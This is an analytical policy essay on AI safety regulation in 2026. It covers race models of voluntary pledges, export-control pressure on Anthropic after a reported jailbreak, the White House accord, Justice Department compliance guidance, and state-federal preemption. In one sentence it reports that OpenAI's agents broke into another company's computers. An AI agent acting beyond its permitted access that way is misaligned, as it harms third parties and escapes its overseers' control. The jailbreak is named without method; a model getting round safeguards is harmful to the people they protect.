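Opponents of blanket rules can find support in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021). In its model, two teams race for a large prize. A team that takes precautions pays for them and moves at normal speed, while a team that skips them moves faster but may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. Teams gradually copy whichever behaviour is doing better.

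In one example of a race between two teams, skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If both teams skip them, they earn the prize at 1.5 times the normal rate but keep it only if no disaster happens. At a one-in-three risk of disaster, these effects cancel out, because 1.5 multiplied by two-thirds is 1. Below that risk, the teams are better off as a group if they skip the precautions. Above about 78%, caution spreads without intervention. Between the two figures, the teams face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if both were careful, but a careful team loses the prize to a faster one, so carelessness spreads.

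Punishing every careless team helps in the middle range but does damage below it, where it stops risks that are worth taking under the model's assumptions. A regulator can avoid this mistake only if it knows the risk, and it usually doesn't early in a technology's life. Han and colleagues therefore let the teams choose whether to pledge. A team that pledges takes precautions if its rival pledges too, and otherwise races. A team that breaks its pledge is punished by its rival or by an outside institution, while a team that never pledged can race freely. They found that this arrangement led to socially beneficial outcomes in every kind of short race they considered.

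The pledge works partly because a team that refuses it can no longer exploit a careful rival, since the rival will race too. This answers the worry about dissenters better than Hardin's proposal for coercion agreed on by a majority, because no team is forced to make the pledge.

However, the model assumes that a disaster wipes out the gains of the team that took the risk and harms nobody else, so "socially beneficial" mostly means good for the developers. In the model, speed is the better choice at a one-in-four risk of disaster, but few people outside the companies would accept such odds if the disaster were a pandemic. Including the public's losses would shrink the range in which carelessness is worthwhile, perhaps to almost nothing for the most dangerous AI systems.

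These pledges are also less voluntary than the White House and Seoul commitments, because somebody punishes a team that breaks one. SB 53 is a closer match, although it requires large developers in California to write a framework. The model is therefore an argument for letting companies choose their promises and then holding them to those promises. It does little to support having no enforcement at all.

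In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (*PNAS*, 2026), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari analysed a different danger, that a weak rule can make AI less safe than no rule. In their model, one company builds a general-purpose system and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

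A minimum safety standard can backfire, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without any rule, a developer provides 6 units of safety and its customer, a medical company, adds 2, for a total of 8. The state then requires the medical company's finished product to reach 7. The developer can now cut its contribution to 3, because the medical company is legally required to make up the difference. The medical company adds 4 units to reach the minimum, so patients get 7 units of safety instead of 8, and the developer has shifted much of the cost onto the medical company.

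Laufer and colleagues found this effect when a weak rule applied only to the company that adapts the system. A stronger standard that also covered the company supplying the system could leave both better off than no regulation, because each could rely on the other to do its share. This is a case of Hardin's mutual coercion between a supplier and its customer rather than between two rivals.

Their result counts against regulating only the uses of AI, which people often recommend because it seems to interfere less with developers. It is less of a problem for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which apply to the developers themselves. But a legislature can't use the model to determine where a standard stops being too weak, and the model assumes a regulator that can reliably observe safety and punish violations. A state that relies on companies' own reports and fines of $1 million is much less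 able to do either.

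## Government threats behind voluntary agreements

In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models, while the administration was calling its policy voluntary. California's safety law, by contrast, has not taken any frontier model off the market. Some critics conclude that informal pressure coerces developers more than a statute does.

Such pressure, usually called jawboning, occurs when an official asks a company to do something that no rule requires and states or hints that refusing will have consequences. Officials can also apply an old statute to something its drafters did not foresee, which gives a demand legal force without new legislation. The first federal safety duty for frontier developers came about this way.

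### A reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can't impose new duties on companies unless a statute gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

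Under the order, a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Nobody needed permission to train or release a model, but anyone who wilfully withheld information required under the Act could face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

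Republican politicians and free-market groups objected that this was a misuse of emergency power. They argued that Congress had passed the Act so that a president could get steel, weapons or medical supplies made in a crisis, and that there was no comparable crisis in AI. They asked which industry would be safe from similar demands if a president could use the Act to demand test results from a software company. Congress had never voted on whether AI developers should report anything.

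Defenders of the order could point out that the Act also lets the president gather information about industry, and that the Commerce Department had long used it to send companies compulsory surveys in peacetime. This is a good defence of asking who is training very large models, but a less convincing one of a standing duty to share safety results, which looks more like supervising an industry than surveying it. No court settled the question. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring quarterly reports but never completed it, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

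The 2023 reporting duty resembles parts of SB 53, and someone who objects to all compelled reporting will object to both. The complaint about emergency power is narrower because it concerns who imposed the duty. A person could accept every item on Biden's list and still think Congress should have written it. The threshold and the required information were public, though, so a developer could find out what it had to report and when.

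### When does persuasion become a threat?

The leading American case on jawboning concerns paperback books. In the 1950s Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from obscene publications. The commission could not fine or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions to the attorney general. It also sent the lists to the police, and an officer would then visit distributors to ask what they had done about the books. One distributor stopped selling them and returned his unsold copies.

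Four publishers sued, and the state replied that the commission had only given advice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the publishers. Justice William Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". He also objected that the commission gave publishers no notice or hearing before listing a book, and that no judge supervised it.

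The Court returned to the problem in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo supervised insurers and banks in New York. According to the association, a gun-rights group, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 that she would overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official, in context, to be threatening government action in order to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's words and tone, her power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing. Officials may still criticise a company and try to persuade it, but an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat because it uses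 the same power.

Proving such a claim is difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks later, people whose posts had disappeared from social media blamed federal pressure on the platforms. They lost because they couldn't show that the platforms had acted on the officials' requests rather than their own policies. Nozick's condition about motive raises the same difficulty, since a company that would have complied anyway isn't coerced. In 2025, a federal appeals court also blocked the gun group's claim against Vullo, deciding that she was personally immune from it.

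The doctrine also protects only speech. An official who threatens a developer until it hires an auditor isn't obviously suppressing what anybody says. The developer would have a much better case if the official wanted its chatbot to stop criticising the president, or its chief executive to stop criticising the Pentagon. Without a connection to speech, the developer would have to argue that the official had exceeded his legal powers or denied it a fair procedure.

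### Eighteen days in June 2026

In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI that let companies voluntarily submit their models for government review. The Cato Institute cites the decision not to create a system for vetting models before release as an example of the government claiming to limit its own power. It adds that officials have kept informal ways to block or withdraw a model whenever they want.

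On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that led to the letter. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

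The restriction also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

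The Commerce Department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, according to Digital Applied (2026), a technology consultancy. In such a letter, officials tell one company that a product requires a licence, instead of publishing a rule for the whole industry. The department had sent Nvidia one about its chips in 2022, but applying the method to a publicly available model was a large step. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described it as an escalation in the use of export controls.

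Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June. According to Cyber Security News (2026), he wrote in his letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic restored access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had first agreed to security commitments.

### What each side says happened

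The government says the models were a security risk that the company refused to address. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who compared developers to drunk drivers, said in his October interview that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model after the government learned it was jailbroken. He said export controls followed within two hours. Cyber Security News attributes the security concerns to reviewers at the National Security Agency as well as to Amazon. If so, the government didn't rely on one company's word alone. According to Bove (2026) in Fortune, Lutnick wrote when the controls ended that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

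Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern. This may not contradict Michael, since officials might have described the jailbreak in conversation rather than in the letter. But Anthropic would still have had no written statement of what it had to fix. Rasser says it remains unclear what the technical claims were, whether anyone independent had confirmed them, and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

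If Michael's account is right, it strengthens the government's position on the danger but weakens its claim to rely on voluntary cooperation. The penalty came two hours after the company refused the officials' request, so the request was never really optional.

Rasser also thinks an outside observer could reasonably suspect that personal hostility played a part in June. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the department could use its models, and Michael had publicly called Amodei "a liar". The timing is weak evidence by itself, because the jailbreak, if it was real, would also have worried officials who had no quarrel with the company. Rasser argues that even a government with good evidence should have to put it through a regular procedure, so his case doesn't rely on the suspicion.

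The security commitments that ended the shutdown are especially hard to classify as voluntary or coerced. No statute required them, and the government was offering Anthropic something valuable compared with its position on 29 June, when its best models were offline. But compared with Anthropic's position on 11 June, the government had taken access away and was returning it in exchange for the commitments. The same two baselines apply to the slave owner who proposes to skip a beating, so whether Anthropic agreed freely depends mostly on whether the government was entitled to impose the controls.

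### Was the letter lawful?

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on "deemed export" rules, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as exporting it to that person's country. Rasser reports a doubt raised in a Harvard Law Review analysis: when a foreign national types a question into a model running on American servers, the software never leaves the country, and the user receives only an answer.

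The government could reply that a foreign user can get dangerous technology from a model's answers without ever holding the software, for example if a jailbroken model will write a tool for attacking computer networks. This argument is reasonable for models that reliably produce such things. But most answers from the same models are recipes, essays and ordinary computer code, so the government would have to explain why all access needed a licence.

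Legion LegalTech, a customer, filed the first lawsuit on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded every source of statutory authority the government might cite. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left a judge with little to decide, and the court appears not to have ruled on the merits by early December. Anthropic negotiated instead of leading the challenge, perhaps because it took the security problem seriously or because a lawsuit would have taken longer than an agreement. Either way, the government's legal theory went untested, and officials can use it again.

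Anthropic objected to the procedure, not to the idea that the state may stop a release. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company saying that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The White House accord

Three months later, on 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with Trump. It is officially titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but most people call it the White House accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *White House, major AI developers reach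 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the agreement as a self-regulatory framework.

Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team with the authority to apply those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

The signatories write that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article on Homeland Security News Wire by someone who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the federal government, says that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a sentence. The word "will" appears only at the end, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly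 to establish standards and best practices". Under a literal reading, a company could keep its word by attending the meetings, even if it hired no auditor.

According to this criticism, the accord compels nothing. It has no legal force, is less detailed than the 2023 promises, and does not change the companies' commercial reasons to keep advancing. Trump said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect" and called it "morally binding".

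Another criticism is that the companies signed because they feared the consequences of refusing. The Cato Institute calls the negotiation behind such agreements only "nominally voluntary" and suggests that companies may have had to choose between negotiating and facing undisclosed sanctions. All the signatories had seen the government shut down Anthropic's best models in June. Nvidia needs the government's permission to export its most advanced chips to some countries. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding regulation.

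These facts show that the government could have threatened the companies, not that it did. No signatory appears to have said publicly that an official threatened it over the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for much stricter rules earlier that month, so they needed little persuading, and a company loses almost nothing by declaring what it believes other companies should do. The possibility of regulation is also a poor example of an improper threat. Congress is entitled to pass a law on frontier AI, so a company that signs in the hope of avoiding one is responding to a lawful alternative. It would be different if an official had told a company that its export licences depended on signing.

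The government can have forced companies into an agreement that also commits them to nothing, so both criticisms can be true. The combination is worse than either problem alone, because a vague promise doesn't protect a company from an official who decides that it hasn't cooperated. Since the accord uses "should", a company can never prove that it has done enough. If the accord had stated that each company "shall" hire an auditor by a certain date, a company that did so could point to the text.

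The Cato Institute emphasises this gap in its assessment of the accord. It likes the flexibility, especially that companies can choose an auditor without a government licence. But it asks who will decide whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit will protect the company from legal action, and whether the sanction for failure would be a fine or an export ban. It also says that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks its public commitment, since the commission can act against deceptive business practices. That would give the accord some legal force, although the wording "we believe each company should" would be difficult to enforce.

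The companies made more definite promises on 3 December, after meeting officials. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates given by the White House:

- by 31 December 2026, each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place;
- by 31 January 2027, it would have minimum standards for those controls, and would "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

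Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still called the accord nonbinding. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that the parties hadn't fully defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor. An auditor who starts work by New Year may therefore wait a month for minimum standards to audit against. Unlike the September text, the deadlines make failure visible, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor.

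### Michael's threat

Between the signing and those deadlines, a senior official said publicly what might happen to a company that didn't cooperate. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that oversees the accord, began work in mid-October. It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is one of its vice chairs and handles the government's relations with the developers.

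The day after the task force's first full meeting, Michael gave the interview in which he described the June episode. The Information, in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, summarised him as vowing to use a range of executive powers against uncooperative labs. Stan reports that someone at the White House had earlier suggested using export controls for this purpose, and that Michael agreed it would be appropriate. Michael cited earlier limits on exporting encryption and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool. He also said people could count on the president "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

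Michael's statement comes close to a textbook threat under the factors in *Vullo*. He named a consequence, holds an office with influence over the companies, and cited an occasion when the government had imposed it. But by "a real issue" he might have meant only a serious danger, in which case he was describing emergency policy. He was also talking about cooperation on safety, not about what anybody may say, so the First Amendment test might not apply. The Cato Institute thinks his statement could count as jawboning. That seems a fair description of the pressure, even if a court might not call it unlawful.

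"Cooperate" is the most worrying word because a company can avoid Michael's sanction only by satisfying an official, who might ask for a security fix one month and a change in the company's political tone the next. Under SB 53, a company can avoid a fine by doing what the statute and its own framework require. Michael's interview came more than two weeks after the accord was signed, so it can't explain why anyone signed, but it may have helped to produce the dates in December.

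### Prosecutors and a promised list of laws

The Justice Department has a Super Intelligence Task Force, separate from the White House one. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memorandum on 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. The National Law Review lists six functions, including organising criminal and civil AI cases, preventing overlapping investigations, recommending priorities, and writing guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance. Much of the task force's stated purpose is to pursue foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. But ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that one of its leaders, Stephen Weiss, said the department would use its legal tools as a deterrent and press companies to maintain internal safeguards.

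The department issued the compliance guidance on 3 December, the same day the companies agreed to their deadlines. It concerns businesses that develop, deploy or use AI, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo*. Trump ordered agencies in September to call AI "Super Intelligence", so the term doesn't limit the guidance to frontier models. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that Weiss recommended limiting the authority a company gives its AI agents, monitoring the agents' effects in real time, and welcoming independent testing.

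STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) points out that the guidance is for prosecutors evaluating a company and doesn't create a new offence. Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges and on what terms to settle. In theory, then, a developer that has broken no law can safely ignore the guidance. But a developer whose agents have broken into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did, has a strong reason to welcome independent testers before a prosecutor asks about them.

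This is still pressure without a specific rule, but it is better than Michael's warning. The department has told companies in advance what prosecutors will look for, and that guidance matters only if a company has violated the law. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said the guidance should make the department's assessments more predictable.

At a conference on 4 November, Michael said the White House task force would publish all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A month later, the task force appears not to have published the list. The prosecutors' guidance is no substitute, because it covers how to judge a company's compliance with the law, not which laws apply. Until the list appears, companies have to guess which existing powers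 Michael has in mind. He said he wanted to give Americans confidence in the companies, since otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that "could kill the industry". He was, in effect, defending executive discretion as a way to avoid a statute.

### A published statute and a discretionary threat

The June letter and SB 53 are useful to compare because both rest on a real legal power and both applied to Anthropic in 2026.

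| | SB 53 | The letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Thresholds, duties and deadlines were public before the law took effect | It took effect the day it arrived |
| Stated reasons | The attorney general must show a court which duty the developer broke | It cited national security without details, by Anthropic's account |
| Proportion | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity | It barred every foreign user, and in practice closed both models to everyone |
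| Appeal | The developer can defend itself in court before it pays | It applied before any court could consider it |
| Equal treatment | Every developer above the thresholds has the same duties | It named one company |

Incident reporting shows the difference in notice most clearly. California specifies which events a developer must report and by when. The Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and said it would not tolerate failure, which gives a cautious company little idea of how much reporting is enough.

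A developer that earned about 60% of its turnover from the withdrawn models would lose roughly 11 days' turnover in 18 days offline, if its customers bought nothing else in the meantime. That is about 3% of annual turnover, the same as Europe's maximum fine. A wilful breach of export controls is also a crime, punishable by up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. These penalties help to explain why Anthropic shut out Americans too, when the alternative was to guess its users' nationality.

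A threat can also change a company's behaviour even if nobody carries it out. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that refusing an official's request will cost it $500 million in lost sales. Its expected loss is $25 million, so it will agree to any request that costs less than that, whether or not the request has anything to do with safety. By contrast, a $1 million fine for failing to publish a framework is a smaller penalty and gives the company a reason only to publish one.

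A company in this position can sue, as Legion LegalTech did, so the Cato Institute goes too far when it says that such a company has no way to turn to the courts. But Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the law that ordinarily lets judges set aside arbitrary actions by federal agencies, so a challenger usually has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Many mistaken decisions do neither. A developer might also hesitate to sue a department if it will soon need a licence from it.

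Equal treatment is the hardest to judge, because only Anthropic's models had the reported jailbreak. If the government would have sent OpenAI or Google the same letter for the same flaw, singling out one company was no more unfair than recalling one brand of car. Nobody outside the government can tell whether it would have, because there is no published standard. Hayek's preference for general rules over commands is relevant because even an honest official using this power can't show that he is being fair.

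The claim that jawboning coerces more than legislation is too broad. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last more than twice as long as the June shutdown before any court reviewed the evidence, and informal pressure can be weak, as the poorly kept promises of 2023 suggest. But the claim holds when an official can shut down a company's product, won't define what would make him do it, and doesn't have to explain himself afterwards. Opponents of mandatory rules who accept such an arrangement to avoid a law like SB 53 have probably chosen the more coercive option.

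### Speed and secrecy

Officials have a serious defence of discretion, which is that they can act faster than Congress. If a jailbreak lets anybody use a model to attack hospitals, attackers can exploit it while legislators hold hearings. The Commerce Department acted within about a day of the jailbreak report, while Congress had still passed no general law on frontier AI more than three years after Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for one. Nor could any legislator in 2023 have listed every danger that officials would worry about in 2026. Discretion can also be narrower than legislation. The letter put no burden on the developers it didn't name, and Lutnick withdrew it once he was satisfied.

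Secrecy can be necessary as well. An official who published a full account of the flaw would be telling attackers how to exploit it. The evidence might also come from intelligence agencies, which protect their sources even when a company would find the details useful.

These are good reasons to act before explaining, but much weaker reasons never to explain. The government could have described the jailbreak to Anthropic's security staff without telling the public, and it had 18 days to do so after the immediate danger was over. Judges can also examine secret evidence in private. The need for speed doesn't justify the breadth of the order either, since officials could have asked for a fix to the particular flaw, or temporary limits on the riskiest uses, before cutting off every foreign user.

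Rasser proposes to keep the speed and remove most of the discretion. Congress would create an agency to review the security of frontier models, give it purpose-built emergency powers, and protect it from capture. He answers the objection that industry or politicians would control such an agency by arguing that the June episode was already close to capture, since an unconfirmed claim from one technology company led to the shutdown of another's product. This oversimplifies a little, because Amazon builds rival models but has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had something to lose from the shutdown. Reviewers at the National Security Agency may also have checked the claim.

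His proposal would still let the government switch off a model overnight. A libertarian who thinks nobody should have that power will reject it. But the government has already shown that it can do this under existing law, so refusing to pass a statute would leave the power in place without his safeguards.

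## State rules, national reach and federal pressure on states

Congress could replace both the executive's informal pressure and the state laws with a single statute, but it hasn't. Meanwhile, legislators in California, New York and Illinois are writing rules for models that people use in all fifty states. Some opponents say this lets one state coerce the whole country.

### How one state's rule reaches the others

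The pseudonymous writer lockestep1776 points out in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* that a developer trains a frontier model once and serves it everywhere. The developer can't afford to train a different model for each state, and few companies would give up California's 39 million people, so it will probably follow the strictest large state's rule everywhere. People in other states then have to live with the decisions of legislators they can't vote out.

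Incident reporting is already a small example of this. lockestep1776 concludes that New York's 72-hour deadline will in effect replace California's 15-day one from January, even for companies based in California. A company could still wait another 12 days to report to California, but it would gain little.

"Coercion" describes the developer's position better than that of a Texan who uses its model. California threatens to fine the developer but doesn't threaten the Texan, so on Nozick's account it isn't coercing him. He can still object that he has no say in California's rules. How much this matters depends on the rule. A published safety framework barely affects him and may even be useful to him, while an order shutting down a model could take away something he uses every day.

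People who want Congress rather than the states to lead on AI don't all want weak rules. When Newsom signed SB 53, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs said the "biggest danger" was the precedent it set for states to lead instead of Congress, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). But Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, want decisive action, and they want Congress to take it because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

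The same argument applies to a state that doesn't require safeguards for frontier models, because people elsewhere bear some of the consequences of that policy too. If Texas let a developer release a model without safeguards and somebody used it to start a pandemic, Californians would die because of a policy they couldn't vote on.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The legal version of the objection relies on the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this power also limits what states can do when Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly forbids states from favouring their own businesses over those of other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with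 its local benefits.

Frontier safety laws don't seem to favour local businesses. SB 53 applies the same thresholds to every developer. The San Francisco Standard reports that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are based in California, so the state has mostly burdened its own industry. Opponents therefore have to rely on either the *Pike* test or a rule against state laws that control business elsewhere.

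The Supreme Court made both arguments harder to sustain in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa would have to rebuild their barns or lose their California customers. The pork producers argued that the Constitution almost always forbids a state law that in practice controls commerce outside the state.

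All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that many ordinary state laws affect behaviour in other states, and that companies selling in several states must normally comply with the laws of each. The producers also lost under *Pike*, but only by five votes to four. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden on interstate trade. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against them because she thought judges couldn't weigh that burden against the moral benefit of treating pigs better. Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried that a state could next ban goods made by workers who earn less than its preferred minimum wage.

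A state defending an AI safety law would start in a better position than California did in defending its pork law, since it would be protecting its residents' lives and not only their moral views about farming in Iowa. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* warns against treating AI regulation like regulating "pencils and pork bellies". The two do differ, because a farmer can keep a separate herd for California but a developer can't keep a separate frontier model. But a developer can easily write a separate report for each state, so the difference matters little until states impose conflicting rules on the model itself.

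A demanding rule might still be vulnerable under the *Pike* test. Suppose a California rule costs developers $1 billion a year across the country and prevents $5 billion of expected harm to Americans. California has about 12% of the population, so its share of the benefit is about $600 million. The national benefits exceed the costs, but a judge who counted only local benefits would find that the costs were larger. Even then, the costs might not be "clearly excessive", and judges rarely have such precise figures.

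*Ross* also left in place an older objection to state laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. The objection is weak when a company headquartered in San Francisco raises it against California, which is regulating what happens on its own territory. Illinois has a weaker connection to that company, though it can point to the company's sales there. The hardest law to defend would be one that limits how an out-of-state company trains an unreleased model at a data centre in another state, such as Tennessee.

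No court appears to have applied *Ross* to a frontier safety law. The nearest attempt was xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI complained that the law failed the *Pike* test and would cover any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever a company had developed it. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before a judge ruled.

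### Acting while Congress doesn't

States reply that somebody has to protect their residents. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens' safety and well-being. Wiener made a similar case for SB 53. If a state has this duty, it is hard to see why it would lose it because the dangerous product is also sold in other states.

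The reply is weaker if Congress considered a rule and decided against it, because a state that acts then isn't filling a gap that Congress overlooked. But Congress hasn't passed a law exempting developers from safety rules, and its members have disagreed too much for anyone to infer from its inaction that it decided to leave developers free of them.

Opponents say that fifty states acting this way would leave companies with a patchwork of contradictory laws. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, cited 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2026. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* replies that most bills fail and that most of those that pass have little to do with private companies. Of 1,136 bills proposed in 2025, 136 became law, and only 26 of those regulated private development or use of AI. Complying with even 26 laws could be expensive if they conflicted, but the three frontier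 laws share their main thresholds and much of their wording.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found no state close to setting a de facto national policy. But it thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for model development, a national industry about which the federal government was building unique expertise. Frontier safety laws regulate model development, so someone could reject the complaint about a patchwork of state AI laws in general and still want Congress to write the frontier rules.

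Companies may also prefer Congress because they expect to get more of what they want from it. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top strategist called the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", while the company's president helped fund a political group that wants the federal government to override state AI laws. Anthropic supported SB 53 but also called federal standards essential to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A company may want one national rule whether it favors strict regulation or hardly any.

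### The moratorium of 2025

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws by passing a statute. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their rules and would not have replaced those rules with a federal safety law.

The Senate's version of the moratorium, proposed by Senator Ted Cruz and his allies, would have required states to suspend their AI rules if they took a share of $500 million in new funding for a federal programme that helps states build broadband networks. Critics feared that the wording could also endanger the roughly $42 billion already in the programme. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new money.

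On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Fewer senators opposed the idea than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The vote is good evidence that supporting the moratorium had become politically damaging, but weaker evidence that almost every senator wanted states to regulate AI.

After the moratorium failed, the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended that agencies limit AI-related funding to states whose rules might make the money less effective, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. On 20 November, Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the yearly defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Four days later, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI wrote that so late an attempt might resemble the failed moratorium, and noted that nobody had yet published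 the text (Bullock 2025). The sponsors withdrew the proposal after strong opposition.

### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose access to part of their broadband money.

Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, created the Justice Department task force on 9 January 2026. Her memorandum gave it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, conflicted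 with federal regulations or was otherwise illegal. It is separate from the department's later Super Intelligence Task Force.

The order couldn't repeal any state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is much friendlier to preemption, agreed at a discussion in May 2026 that this authority "ultimately lies" with Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). A developer that ignored SB 53 because of the order would therefore take a serious legal risk.

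As of early December 2026, the task force appears not to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The Justice Department has supported xAI's challenges to two other state laws, neither of which is a frontier safety law. In April it joined xAI's case against Colorado, arguing that the law compelled discrimination by race and sex, not that Colorado was controlling commerce elsewhere. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images.

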